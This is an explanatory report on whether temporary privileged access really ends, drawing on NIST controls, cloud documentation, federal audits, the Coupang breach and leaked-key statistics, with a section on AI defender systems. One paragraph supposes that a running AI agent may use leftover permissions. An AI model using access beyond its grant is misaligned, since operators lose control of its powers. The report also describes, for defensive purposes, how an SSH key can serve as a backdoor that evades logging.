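# Does Temporary Privileged Access Stay Temporary? Expiring Grants, Lingering Permissions and AI Defenders

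## What is temporary privileged access, and what counts as giving it back?

Temporary privileged access is permission to do things on a computer system that ordinary users cannot do. An organization gives it to a person or program for a limited time, task or emergency and intends to take it back. In a typical case, a company's payment server fails at one in the morning. The engineer on call can read the server's logs but cannot restart its services or change its settings. She asks for administrator rights until 5 a.m., gets them and repairs the server. The company expects her to have only her original access after the rights expire.

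Her permissions changed that night, but who she is and how she logs in did not. Her identity is the fact that she is this person and no other. Her account is the company's record of her on its systems. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a subscriber's account in its digital identity guidelines as an established record of a person, the person's attributes and the associated means of logging in. A credential is what she uses to prove that the account is hers, such as a password or a cryptographic key. A permission is a right to do something that the system otherwise restricts. According to NIST's glossary entry for *privilege*, an authority defines such rights and writes them into policy or rules. NIST warns in its digital identity *Glossary* that many terms in the field lack a single, consistent definition.

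Privileged access is what the engineer lacked at one o'clock. NIST defines a *privileged user* as someone authorized, and therefore trusted, to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not perform. These include changing other people's accounts, security settings or production data. One person can have several accounts, one account can have several credentials, and programs have accounts too. An administrator who removes one account or credential may therefore leave another working.

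Many administrators never give their access back because nobody meant it to end. Microsoft says organizations used to make users permanent administrators, always active in the role. This is standing access, which stays live until someone removes it, whether or not anyone is using it. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management service adds the "eligible" administrator, whose role is inactive until she goes through a procedure to activate it. The industry calls this just-in-time access. Under Microsoft's definitions, eligibility can itself be permanent or run between two dates. An engineer with permanent eligibility has no administrator rights until she activates the role, but she can start that procedure at any time. When her temporary grant ends, she is still eligible to activate the role again, unlike an ordinary user.

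### The life of a grant

The bulletin *Securing Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Feldman, 2016) covers the keys that people and programs use to log in to servers. It describes a life cycle that fits most kinds of access. Someone formally requests access, and a reviewer approves or denies the request. The next step is provisioning, the technical work that makes the access function. The system logs every use, and the organization reviews the access periodically and terminates it when it is no longer needed.

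Commercial tools handle this in a few screens. *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* describes the process in Google Cloud. An administrator first creates an entitlement, which sets who may request access, which roles (bundles of permissions) they may request, and the longest time they may have them. An engineer then chooses a duration up to that maximum and, if the entitlement requires it, writes a justification. If the entitlement also requires approval, a request for immediate access lapses unless an approver responds within 24 hours. Once the request succeeds, the tool assigns her the roles with a time condition and removes them when the grant ends.

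Twenty-four hours is a long time when payments are down, so some organizations drop the approval step in such cases. *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, an internal guide from the marketing-software company Emarsys, requires peers or managers to approve access during business hours but lets an engineer get full access without approval during on-call hours. Emergency access that skips normal approval and is checked afterwards is called break-glass access. Emarsys still puts a time limit on elevated access and audits it. The engineer may well have got her rights at one o'clock without another person's agreement, in which case it matters more that the grant ends, because nobody reviewed it beforehand.

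A grant can end in three ways. One is revocation, a deliberate act. A security officer can revoke the engineer's rights because something looks wrong, or the engineer can give them up herself. Google Cloud's *Withdraw grants* explains how holders can end an active grant once the privileged task is complete. Withdrawal still depends on the engineer choosing to act, so it won't happen if she falls asleep first.

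A grant can also end when an event chosen beforehand by the organization occurs. For example, closing the repair ticket might remove the rights automatically. This works only if some system registers the event. A change of job is usually recorded in personnel records, but whether a server is working properly again is a judgment that somebody has to record before it can end the grant.

The third way is expiry, where a grant ends at a time fixed in advance. The rights lapse at five o'clock whether or not the server works. Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.privilegedaccessmanager.v1* describes a system that takes access back automatically once the requested duration is over. A lease is a form of expiry in which the grant lapses after a fixed term unless someone or something renews it. One grant can combine all three ways, with the five o'clock limit as a backstop in case nobody revokes it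 sooner.

Logs can record these endings separately. In Google Cloud's programmer reference, *Privileged Access Manager V1 API*, the status "revoked" means that a user took the access away, and "ended" means that the system removed it when the time ran out. Another status, "expired", is easy to miscount because it marks a request that nobody approved in time and that never gave any access.

### Accounts that should disappear and accounts that should not

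The most detailed public rules on these matters are in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls that NIST publishes for federal agencies and anyone else who wants to use it. Its account management control, AC-2, distinguishes three types of account that are easy to confuse.

Organizations set up temporary accounts through their normal procedures to meet a short-term need that is not urgent. They activate emergency accounts in a crisis, when speed matters, so activation may bypass the normal authorization process. Accounts of last resort are seldom used; an example is a local login for special tasks or for times when the network is down. Under an enhancement to the control, AC-2(2), organizations automatically remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts after a period they choose. The stated reason is that automatic removal is more consistent than removal at "the convenience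 of the system administrator". Accounts of last resort stay available and are exempt from automatic disabling or removal dates.

The exemption makes sense, since a last-resort login that had expired unnoticed would fail when someone needed it. It also means that such an account is standing access, however rarely anyone uses it. If the engineer had repaired the server through a shared last-resort login, there would be no grant to end in the morning, and taking the access back from her would mean changing the password.

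The rule has two gaps. First, it doesn't cover every system. Open Security Architecture's *AC-02 Account Management*, a public listing of the control, includes automatic removal in the moderate and high baselines, the minimum sets of controls for systems where a breach would do more serious damage, but not in the low baseline. Second, the rule covers whole accounts. The engineer received an extra role on her everyday account, which she still needs after the role ends at five o'clock. Her case fits a different enhancement, AC-2(7), under which organizations revoke access when a privileged role is "no longer appropriate". This enhancement sets no deadline, and Open Security Architecture's listing places it in none of the three baselines. AC-2 itself requires periodic reviews, and notice to account managers when a person's need for access changes. But an organization could still comply fully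 with its rule on temporary accounts while leaving the removal of temporary roles to somebody's judgment.

### Three tests of reversion

Reversion is the return of a holder's usable permissions to what they were before a temporary grant. People can disagree about whether it has happened because they check different things, so it helps to distinguish three tests. A grant passes the record test when the system that issued it lists it as ended. It passes the use test when the holder can no longer exercise the permission. It passes the remnant test when no derived grant still gives access. A derived grant is a session, key, account or rule created with the permission.

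The engineer's grant passes the record test soon after five. In Google Cloud's *View grants in Privileged Access Manager*, the status "Ended" means the grant is over and the tool has removed the roles. Anyone can check this in the grant's history, which stays available for only 30 days after the grant ends.

The use test can give a different result for a while. A large cloud service keeps copies of its access rules in many places, and a change takes time to reach them all. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives a typical delay of two minutes for a policy edit, though it can take seven minutes or longer. When people get their access through a group, a change to its membership typically takes several minutes and can take hours. Removing someone from the group, which is the step that ends their access, generally takes longer to take effect than adding them.

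Sessions cause longer delays. When a user logs in, the system often issues a token, a digital pass that applications accept without rechecking her rights. Access tokens from Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, last an hour by default. Microsoft explains that even after an administrator cuts a user off completely, an application that relies on such a token may keep admitting her until it expires. Many browser-based applications also issue their own session tokens, which Entra ID cannot directly revoke, and some never send the user back to Entra ID while the token is valid. Microsoft offers a feature that cancels tokens in near real time, but only for applications that support it. An open session is also a derived grant, so one that outlasts the engineer's rights fails both the use test and the remnant test.

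These delays end without anyone acting, but a manual change can leave access in place after the grant ends. Suppose a colleague sees that the repair will overrun and edits the time condition on the engineer's permission directly in the cloud's underlying access system so that she can finish. When the grant ends, the tool removes only permissions that it created and that nobody has since changed outside the tool, so the edited one stays. The engineer remains an administrator for as long as the new condition allows. Google Cloud labels such grants "Modified through IAM", but someone who counts only the grants' statuses would miss the label.

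The remnant test is the hardest to pass. Suppose instead that nobody edits anything, but the engineer's connection keeps dropping during the repair. To get back in quickly, she adds her own login key to the server's administrator account. The server accepts such keys over Secure Shell (SSH), the standard way to log in to a machine remotely. At nine the next morning, the record lists her grant as ended. An auditor checking her everyday account finds the extra role gone and every token expired. But she can still log in as administrator with the key, and so can anyone who has copied it.

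NIST's *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* treats keys of this sort as backdoors. Although the engineer meant no harm, the server handles her key the same way it would handle an intruder's. Creating such a key only requires generating a key pair and adding a line to a file on the server. Organizations often do not audit those files, so an added key may go unnoticed for years. Logins that use it bypass the privileged access management system, which then has no record of what the person did.

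Database research offers an exact answer to how strict the remnant test should be. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes an IBM database whose users could pass their permissions on to one another. It defines revoking a grant as leaving permissions "as if" the grant had never occurred. If A gives a permission to X, X passes it to Y, and A then revokes it from X, Y loses it too, because without A's grant X would have had nothing to pass on.

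A permission survives revocation, however, if it has an independent source, and Griffiths and Wade used the times of the grants to decide whether it does. In their example, B gives X the right to delete records at time 20, X passes it to Y at time 25, and C also gives it to X at time 30. When B revokes its grant at time 35, X keeps the right because C also granted it, but Y loses it because X had it only from B at time 25.

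The same qualification applies to the engineer's night. Her repairs should stay, since "as if it had never occurred" applies to authority and not to work. She may also have created an account for a new backup program, and the company may want to keep that account. However useful the backups are, the account remains a remnant of her grant unless someone with the authority to approve it does so in its own right, which gives it an independent source.

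A database can apply this standard because it records who granted which permissions to whom, though that record can be incomplete. According to the manual page for *REVOKE*, the command that withdraws permissions in the widely used database PostgreSQL, releases before version 16 did not track dependent grants of role membership, so a revocation meant to reach everyone further down the chain had no effect on them. The key on the engineer's server is a harder case because no such chain connects it to her grant, so someone has to search the server to find it.

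### Why the question arises for AI defenders

A defender AI is an AI system that detects and responds to attacks on behalf of an operator, including attacks by other AI systems. The basic terms fit it awkwardly. NIST's digital identity guidelines define the subject of an identity as a person, and in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST is still seeking comment on how an enterprise might identify AI agents.

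On an ordinary day, an operator might let a defender only read logs and raise alarms. Those limits could be too tight during an attack, when stopping the intruder may mean cutting off accounts, isolating machines or rewriting network rules within seconds. NIST's catalogue allows for automatic changes to users' privileges when systems are under duress, and NIST advises organizations to weigh the risk of requiring two people's approval where safety demands an immediate response. An operator who widens a defender's powers relies on being able to take them back. But a defender that can change accounts and rules can also leave behind changes that outlast its access, so the grants it most needs in an attack are among the hardest to reverse completely.

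## How often do people keep access they no longer need?

Much of the public evidence on whether people keep access they no longer need comes from inspectors general, the independent auditors of US government agencies. They take a list of people who have left or changed jobs and check which still have live accounts. Most of these people had ordinary staff access with no end date, so the audits test what happens when somebody has to report an event, such as a resignation, for access to end. They provide little evidence about access that expires on a set date.

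### The tax agency

In June 2025 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had nearly 21,500 employees on administrative leave because they had accepted an offer to resign and be paid for some months without working. About 17,000 of them, or 79 percent, still had access to the IRS network, and over 14,000 could still access at least one sensitive system. Inspectors concluded that these employees had no legitimate business reason to keep their access.

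The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, separately found the same weakness. According to its *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026), the IRS did not consistently revoke authorizations for employees on leave and did not cut off their network access on time. GAO gives no rate, but it describes an unusual year in which more than 25,000 people left the IRS and the workforce shrank by about a quarter. The employees on leave were also still officially employed, typically until September 30, so a process that removes access on the departure date would have left their accounts active in June even if it worked perfectly. The 79 percent is therefore a fair measure of unneeded access in this group that month, but a poor guide to how often agencies fail to remove access after people leave.

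The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, checked 52 people who had used their own devices for work and left the agency between February and July 2025. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the IRS had failed to remove 23 of them, or 44 percent, from its personal-device program. TIGTA raised the matter on October 1, and the IRS removed all 23 the next day. The IRS provided evidence that none of the 23 had accessed its network after leaving.

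TIGTA's *Assessment of Processes to Grant Access to Sensitive Systems* (2024) identified 279 people who still had access to at least one sensitive IRS system in July 2023, even though IRS records listed them as separated. The IRS had already removed all 279 from its network, which it said reduces the risk that someone could get into a sensitive system but does not eliminate it. In total, 91,661 people had access to the systems TIGTA examined, but most of them still needed it, so these figures don't show what share of leavers kept their access. The count of 279 may also be too low, because TIGTA could match only 276 of 364 sensitive systems to the access records in time. The two lists used different names.

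Lingering access is harder to count among contractors. TIGTA's *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024) covers them, and the figures here come from The Washington Times (2024). The IRS listed 18,454 contractor employees as active in April 2023, but the contracts of a tenth of them had ended. Inspectors found 13 people who still had network access and 12 with access to sensitive taxpayer files. In nearly 300 cases, they could not determine what access a former contractor still had. If all of those cases are among the roughly 1,850 people whose contracts had ended, the share who still had access could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 17 percent.

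Sometimes the record shows that access has ended when it has not. The IRS keeps taxpayer data on a cloud system called the Enterprise Data Platform. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026) describes users who kept access to the platform after the IRS removed their entitlements in its central access system. That system should have notified the platform's managers to remove each user, but a setup error kept the notices from reaching them. TIGTA redacted the number of users, but at least some of them logged in. The group had access to 38 datasets, one of which covers more than 360 million individual taxpayers.

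### Border and immigration agencies

The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) has audited access controls at five of the department's agencies. The best-documented rate of lingering access comes from U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for immigration benefits. DHS OIG's *USCIS Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access* (2022) examined a statistical sample of 297 people who left USCIS in fiscal year 2021. The agency aims to disable access within 24 hours, but 98 of the 297 (33 percent) still had network access after that, and 48 had it for at least 22 days. In 83 of the 98 cases, the staff who disable accounts had received late, incorrect or no notice of the departure.

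Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE's access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds*, a news account of the 2023 audit, reports that 159 of 190 former Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) staff, or 84 percent, still had access after their last day. According to HSToday, another news outlet, the audit counted any account that stayed active beyond the person's last workday, so an account closed the next morning would count the same as one left open for two months. Only 25 of the 190 people, or 13 percent, still had access 45 days or more after leaving.

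That is close to the rate at USCIS, where 16 percent of the sample still had access after 22 days. Most of the gap between the two headline rates comes from ICE accounts that closed within 45 days. As a backstop, both agencies were supposed to disable any account that went without a login for a set period, 30 days at USCIS and 45 at ICE. This failed for ICE's 25 accounts. Even when it works, it ends only unused access, because a former employee who kept logging in would restart the count each time.

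In the most recent figures, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) failed to promptly disable 20 percent of the departed employees' accounts that auditors sampled and 15 percent of the departed contractors' accounts they identified, according to Jamison's *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Hundreds of Separated CBP Contractors Still Have System Access, OIG Finds* (2026) gives the counts as 72 of 365 employees and 1,208 of 8,013 contractors who left in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. DHS policy allows three days to disable an account. For 623 of the 1,208 contractors, CBP created the record that triggers removal more than 30 days after the person had left.

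The CBP auditors also found that all of the agency's more than 76,000 network users had access to a highly privileged service account meant for automated tasks, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*. Any of them could have used it to change passwords, permissions and security settings. A count of leavers would not reveal this problem, and employees would have kept this access even after giving up all their temporary rights. CBP has since revoked the excess privileges that auditors identified.

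The fifth DHS audit covered the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Wilkinson (2026) reports in *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds* that TSA also did not consistently disable access for departed employees, but gives no rate. HSToday's *DHS Components that did not Consistently Restrict Access to Systems and Information* reproduces the inspector general's summary of three earlier audits, which describes the same failure at USCIS, ICE and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Auditors have therefore found this failure at all five DHS agencies they examined.

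### Why the rates cannot be pooled

An average of these results would mean little, because the auditors counted different things.

| Group | What counted as keeping access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IRS staff on leave, June 2025 | Network access still live during leave | About 17,000 of nearly 21,500 (79%) |
| IRS personal-device users who left in 2025 | Program access not removed when auditors checked | 23 of 52 (44%) |
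| ICE leavers | Account active after the last workday | 159 of 190 (84%) |
| USCIS leavers, fiscal year 2021 | Network access more than 24 hours after leaving | 98 of 297 (33%) |
| CBP employees who left, fiscal years 2023–2024 | Account not disabled promptly (limit of three days) | 72 of 365 (20%) |
| CBP contractors who left, fiscal years 2023–2024 | Account not disabled promptly (limit of three days) | 1,208 of 8,013 (15%) |

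A different deadline can change the rate a great deal, even if accounts are closed no sooner. If ICE's auditors had allowed three days, some of the 159 accounts would have passed, and ICE's rate might have been closer to CBP's.

The USCIS auditors used a statistical sample, so their result can be generalized to everyone who left that year. If it was a simple random sample, the true share most likely lay between about 28 and 38 percent. FTC OIG's *Audit of the FTC's Controls Over the Offboarding Process* (2025) covered 20 of the 134 full-time employees who left the Federal Trade Commission in fiscal year 2024, chosen by the auditors' own judgment. The agency had closed 5 of 13 accounts with Westlaw, a legal research service, and 1 of 3 with PACER, a database of court records, between 8 and 59 days late. Because the sample was small and hand-picked, these rates can't be generalized to the other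 employees who left or to other agencies.

The type of access also differs from row to row. A former employee with a live network login can still get in, but the IRS had already closed the usual way in for the 279 leavers who still had permissions on sensitive systems, so counting them together would be misleading. None of these rates covers privileged accounts separately. CBP could not identify all of its privileged accounts, so its auditors had no complete list from which to calculate a rate.

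### People who change jobs

Someone's departure from an organization is a clear event, and administrators can respond by removing her whole account. If she instead changes jobs within the organization, she keeps the account and needs new permissions, and she may still need some of the old ones during a handover. If the old permissions stay as new ones are added, they build up from job to job, a problem called privilege creep.

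Of these audits, only CBP's gives a rate for employees who changed jobs within the agency. Auditors identified 3,697 such transfers, and Bureaucracy Times reports that 615 of the transferred employees (17 percent) kept access they no longer needed. Most of them (531) came from CBP's most sensitive offices, which include the Border Patrol and the Office of Intelligence.

That rate is close to the 20 percent for CBP employees who left, but employees who transfer can keep their old access much longer. CBP's access system removes old permissions only on the date of the transfer, because a later removal might delete permissions the employee needs in her new job. If her supervisor enters the transfer a week late, the automatic removal never happens. The backstop for idle accounts does not help, since she still uses her account every day.

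A rate per transfer also understates how much access can build up over a career. If every move had a 17 percent chance of leaving old access in place and nobody removed it in between, about four in ten people would have leftover access after three moves. Real chances will vary from office to office, and a good annual review would lower the total, but CBP could not verify that its required periodic reviews had taken place.

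Elsewhere, the usual finding is that nobody checked whether people still needed their access. DHS OIG found that 864 people changed offices within USCIS in fiscal year 2021, and that USCIS did not formally track whether their access still fitted their work. Some or all of them may have had the right permissions. USCIS had noted the gap in an internal review in May 2017 and missed its May 2022 deadline for fixing it. According to Nextgov, ICE also had no process for tracking the access of people who changed offices.

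Some people have more access than they need from the start, rather than accumulating it through creep. VA OIG's *Audit of Integrated Financial and Acquisition Management System Access Controls* (2026) examined 20 users of a finance and purchasing system at the Department of Veterans Affairs and found that the department had not limited access enough for any of them. Part of the cause was default access. One user asked for a single role and received four, including one that gives access to sensitive purchasing information. The department's twice-yearly reviews did not show default roles, so a supervisor could certify someone's access without seeing all of it. An auditor measuring creep has to compare a person's access before and after a job change, because a single snapshot doesn't show whether excess permissions were left over from the earlier job.

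### The limits of audit evidence

Auditors tend to look where they expect trouble. TIGTA's 2024 assessment followed a leak of wealthy people's tax records and a letter from Congress, and the Veterans Affairs auditors chose their group of users by risk. The rates in such audits are probably higher than a survey of all agencies would find. This bias is less of a concern for the DHS results, because the same failure turned up at five agencies with different jobs and computer systems. But none of these audits covers a private company. A firm might close accounts faster because it has newer software, or more slowly because no inspector publishes its failures, and we can't tell which from the federal figures.

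Poor records can make lingering access look more or less common than it is. When the inspector general checked whether DHS had revoked the identity cards of people who had left, some officials said they deliberately left the revocation date blank because filling it in made reports too large and slowed the system down (The Intercept, 2022). Auditors then could not be sure whether officials had revoked the cards, and a revoked card could look active. FedAgent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors* lists audits from 2007, 2010 and 2018 that had also found weaknesses in how DHS handled the cards. At the Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, staff in 9 of 20 cases recorded an identity card as returned before the person had handed it in.

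People who keep access they no longer need don't necessarily misuse it. TIGTA's review of the Enterprise Data Platform's logs found no unauthorized access to taxpayer records by the users who had kept their access, and the Federal Trade Commission's auditors found no security incidents. The Washington Times reports that the man who leaked tax records was still working on an IRS contract at the time, so promptly removing leavers' access would not have stopped him. However, a log review can miss activity that was never recorded. TIGTA counts seven reports since 2002 on gaps in the IRS's records of who did what, and it found that some sensitive systems lacked adequate controls to detect users taking data out or prevent them from doing so.

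Proven misuse of leftover access is rare among people but may not be among AI agents. Someone who has left a job usually has little reason to log in again, whereas an agent that is still running may try whatever permissions work, including leftover ones. Delays in reporting that access is no longer needed would probably cause problems for both. If a defender AI's extra powers end only when somebody declares the attack over, a late declaration will leave them in place, just as late paperwork left CBP contractors' access in place.

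## How long do forgotten keys and machine accounts stay usable?

A service account is an account that belongs to a program, such as a backup program that logs in to a database every night to copy it, or a shop's website that logs in to a payment provider to charge a card. The program usually logs in with a token or an access key, a long random string that works like a password. Many access keys have no end date. Security firms call service accounts "non-human identities" and call their keys, tokens and passwords "secrets".

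Personnel offices don't track programs, so nobody reports when one is no longer used. If a company switches to a new backup provider, the old program's account stays live until someone remembers it. If the engineer who set up the program leaves, administrators close her account but have no reason to touch the program's account, which may still be in use. In either case, the program's account is orphaned, meaning that its owner has left or its purpose has ended. Rules against idle accounts don't catch an orphaned account that still logs in every night to make backups nobody needs.

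Russian hackers reached Microsoft's corporate email by first taking over an old account from a test system, as Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025) describe in *The Data Enclave Advantage*. The account had access to a highly privileged application, which the hackers used to create more applications and read company mailboxes. The white paper, which promotes a system for temporary data access, attributes the breach to permissions that built up over time, but it doesn't show when or why the account received them.

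Keys are also easy to copy. In one attack on software developers, malware searched thousands of machines for secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that in the data stolen from 6,943 of them, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Deleting one copy does not disable the key, and neither does hiding the place where it leaked. GitGuardian found that some keys on company servers still worked after the companies had closed those servers to the public. To end the access, someone has to revoke the key at the service that accepts it. If a program still needs access, someone also has to issue a new key and switch the program to it, which is called rotation.

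### The Coupang breach

In 2025 a former developer at Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, accessed the personal details of tens of millions of people with a key that should have stopped working. The Ministry of Science and ICT led one official inquiry into the breach, and the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the country's privacy regulator, led the other.

A customer who logs in to Coupang receives an "electronic access pass", which the company's gateway server checks before letting her in. Coupang makes these passes with a signing key, so anyone with the key can forge a pass for any customer without a password. The developer had designed parts of this login system. According to Claims Journal (2026), the ministry found that Coupang failed to invalidate the signing key immediately after the developer left.

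The developer left in late 2024. According to the ministry's timeline, as reported by Digital Today, the attacker tested the method from January 5 to 20, 2025, and began large-scale access on April 14. Coupang closed the route in November 2025, according to its *Update on the November 29 personal information incident*, so the stolen key stayed usable for about a year after the developer left. Replacing the key before April 14 would have prevented the attacker from using the stolen copy for the mass collection.

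Coupang's chief executive told parliament that the company revokes departing employees' access immediately. According to Asia Business Daily, the company says the developer used a stolen signing key, not a staff account. Both statements may well be true. Most staff audits check only whether the person's account was closed, so an audit of this kind would have found nothing wrong.

Coupang needed a signing key to admit its real customers, so it had to rotate the old key rather than just delete it. Rotation might not have been enough, because a new key could also have leaked. Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Hit with Record Fine* reports PIPC's finding that people could view signing keys in plain text even when their work did not require it. The Korea Times (2026) reports that the ministry's team found current developers had stored keys on their laptops, against company rules.

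The ministry's inquiry counted about 33.67 million cases from logs of visits to a page of member information. PIPC's counted about 37.5 million people, after removing repeat visits and members who had since withdrawn and adding people who appeared only in customers' delivery lists. Coupang reports that investigators it hired found signs that the developer kept data from only about 3,000 accounts and later deleted it, and that nobody has confirmed any misuse. PIPC fined the company 624.68 billion won (about $410 million). According to Vimal (2026), in *South Korea issues Won624.68bn fine on Coupang over data breach*, 423.6 billion won of that was for the leak. The rest was for collecting people's data without consent.

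### Retesting leaked keys

The best public measurement of how often old keys stay live comes from keys that developers publish by accident. A developer writes a key into a program's code, then uploads the code to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, where anyone can read the key. GitGuardian scans these uploads and counted 28.65 million new secrets in 2025.

For many well-known services, the company can check whether a key works. It takes keys that worked when it first found them and tests some of them again later. GitGuardian published these results in 2026:

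| Year GitGuardian found the keys | Share still valid | Fall from the group one year younger |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 77% | – |
| 2024 | 70% | 9% |
| 2023 | 66% | 6% |
| 2022 | 64% | 3% |

The last column gives each fall as a proportion of the younger group's share. For example, a fall from 77 to 70 percent is 7 points, or about 9 percent of 77. The falls shrink with age, which suggests that owners who revoke a leaked key mostly do so early, and that a key still valid after the first months tends to stay valid.

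However, the table compares four different groups of keys rather than following one group as it ages. GitGuardian did follow the 2022 keys. Nearly 70 percent of them still worked in January 2025 and just over 64 percent in January 2026, a fall of 8 or 9 percent in a year. That is about three times the 3 percent difference between the 2023 and 2022 groups in the table. The difference in the table is smaller probably because owners have become somewhat quicker to revoke keys. Only 66 percent of the 2023 keys still worked at about the age when nearly 70 percent of the 2022 keys did. Comparing the two groups in the same year therefore understates how quickly old keys stop working.

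The keys found in 2022 still support a weaker form of the conclusion. If GitGuardian found them evenly through the year, they were about two and a half years old on average in January 2025, and owners had revoked them at roughly 13 percent a year. The rate then slowed to about 9 percent. At that rate, half of the keys that worked in January 2026 would still work more than seven years later.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets and managing machine accounts, so it gains if customers find these figures alarming. It also doesn't say how many keys it retested. But whether a key works is a simpler question than most in this field, and the company's interest would more easily affect which keys it chose than the result of each test. Its system can't check many private keys and custom tokens, so the percentages apply only to keys from services it can test.

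Valid keys also don't always give privileged access. GitGuardian estimates that about 10 percent of working secrets pose little risk, for instance because they only open a test system. Many of the others may belong to hobby projects. Developers who publish keys by accident may also be more careless than average, so the figures may overstate how long a typical company's keys stay valid.

Leaked keys could also be revoked sooner than other forgotten keys, which would bias the results the other way. A leak gives the owner a strong reason to revoke a key, and GitGuardian emails developers when it detects one, although it sent only 2.5 million such emails in 2025. Nobody has a similar reason to look for a forgotten key that never leaked. Among customers of GitGuardian's product for managing machine accounts, 60 percent of the rule violations were keys that had stayed in use well past their replacement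 date. Because this is a share of violations, it doesn't show what share of all keys were overdue.

### How 13 days and four years can both be right

Truffle Security (2026), which also scans code for leaked secrets, analyzed over a billion uploads to public and private code stores and reports a median time to revocation of 13 days. If that median covered every working key that leaked, half of them would be revoked within two weeks, whereas GitGuardian found that 77 percent of its 2025 keys still worked. Truffle Security's summary doesn't explain which keys the median covers, so the figure is weak evidence and the two results could still be compatible.

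Suppose developers leak 100 working keys in a year and owners revoke 23 of them. If the twelfth of those 23 is revoked on day 13, the median time to revocation is 13 days. The median leaves out the 77 keys that still work, because they have no revocation date. This kind of median measures only how quickly owners revoke the keys they do revoke, so it would stay at 13 days even if the other 77 were never revoked.

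The results also depend on how a firm counts keys that don't work. Most secrets that scanners find can't be confirmed as working. In the malware haul, at least 3,760 of 33,185 distinct secrets (11 percent) still worked. A firm that counted the rest as quickly revoked would get a short median lifetime. GitGuardian's retest excludes them from the start, which raises the share that survive. Companies may also fix leaks in private code faster than individuals fix leaks in public code, and Truffle Security's data include both.

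### How overdue grants pile up

A small rate of failure can produce a large number of overdue grants if each failure lasts a long time. Suppose an organization issues λ grants a week and each stays live for W weeks on average. Over a long period of T weeks it issues λT grants, which are live for a total of λTW weeks. Dividing that total by T gives the average number live at any moment:

L = λW

This is Little's law. It holds even if some grants last a day and others last years, as long as the rate of new grants and the average lifetime stay steady.

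If an organization issues 10 temporary grants a week, each meant to last a day, and administrators remove nine of them on time but leave the tenth for two years, about 105 grants will be live at any time. About 104 of these are grants that administrators didn't remove on time, since one is added each week and lasts 104 weeks. The other nine grants each week last only a day, so they add an average of 1.3 to the total. The long-lasting grants are overdue after their first day, so about 104 of the 105 live grants are overdue.

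A rate of lingering access means little unless readers know whether the auditor started from grants issued or from grants still live. In the same organization, an auditor who followed new grants would correctly report that administrators removed 90 percent on time, and one who listed the temporary grants live on a given morning would correctly report that 99 percent were overdue. The number of overdue grants also depends on when the audit takes place. It takes two years to reach 104, and an auditor who arrived six months after the organization began issuing grants would find only about 26.

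We can also use the formula to compare remedies. Raising on-time removal from 90 to 95 percent would halve the overdue stock to about 52. Keeping on-time removal at 90 percent but ending every leftover grant after 90 days would cut it to about 13. Without the 90-day limit, administrators would have to remove nearly 99 percent of grants on time to get the same result. If on-time removal stayed at 90 percent and nobody ever removed the leftovers, the stock would keep growing by 52 a year.

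### Permissions that come back

Unlike a key, which either works or doesn't, a service account can gain and lose permissions many times. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) tracked such changes in one large Azure tenant, an organization's own section of Microsoft's cloud, using about 100 snapshots taken over roughly a year. About 11,000 machine identities held permissions at the start, and some 20,000 more appeared later, including old ones that became active again. At that rate, if a tenth of the additions were needed only briefly but stayed live for two years, the tenant would hold about 4,000 orphaned identities.

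Parisel recorded each identity's full set of roles at every snapshot. Whenever an identity moved from one set of roles to another, he drew an arrow from the first to the second. Some arrows form loops, so an identity can leave a set of roles and later return to it. A loop is an "oscillator" if every arrow in it has another running directly back, and a "ratchet" if at least one does not. In a ratchet, for example, an identity might move directly from Reader (can only view things) to Owner (has full control), but return only through Contributor (can make changes).

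Despite its name, a ratchet loop always leads back to where it started, and it need not involve any increase in power. Five identities in a smaller group of about 20 shared the same ratchet, which Parisel's method encodes as 1/30. His coding table defines 1/30 as three one-way steps that leave the privilege score unchanged.

To find lasting patterns, Parisel searched for ratchets in windows of different lengths, from 5 snapshots to nearly the whole year. In the main group of about 1,200 identities, 132 (11 percent) showed a ratchet at enough window lengths to count as stable. The strongest ratchet appeared at 18 of 21 lengths.

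He then tested whether a single short window of 15, 18 or 21 snapshots could predict which identities would be stable. Across the three tests in the main group, 282 of 288 positive predictions were correct, a precision of 97.9 percent. All six errors came from the 15-snapshot window, so the paper's claim of zero false positives holds only for the 18- and 21-snapshot windows. The test missed 29 percent of the stable ratchets at 15 snapshots and 19 percent at 21.

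This is weaker evidence of prediction than the precision suggests, because all the windows, as the paper defines them, end at the same snapshot, so the longer ones contain the short one. A ratchet in the short window will often appear in the longer ones simply because they overlap. Parisel acknowledges that he tested the method on the same period that supplied the correct answers, and treats the scores as upper limits. He has not tested whether ratchets lead to security incidents, and the method does not model just-in-time access.

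The study is more useful as a warning about when to check for reversion. An auditor who finds an identity back at Reader could record its Owner access as ended, although it may return to Owner the next month. Parisel would rate the identity by the most powerful set of roles it cycles through. That is reasonable if an automated process restores the access without a new decision, but too strict if someone reviews and approves each return.

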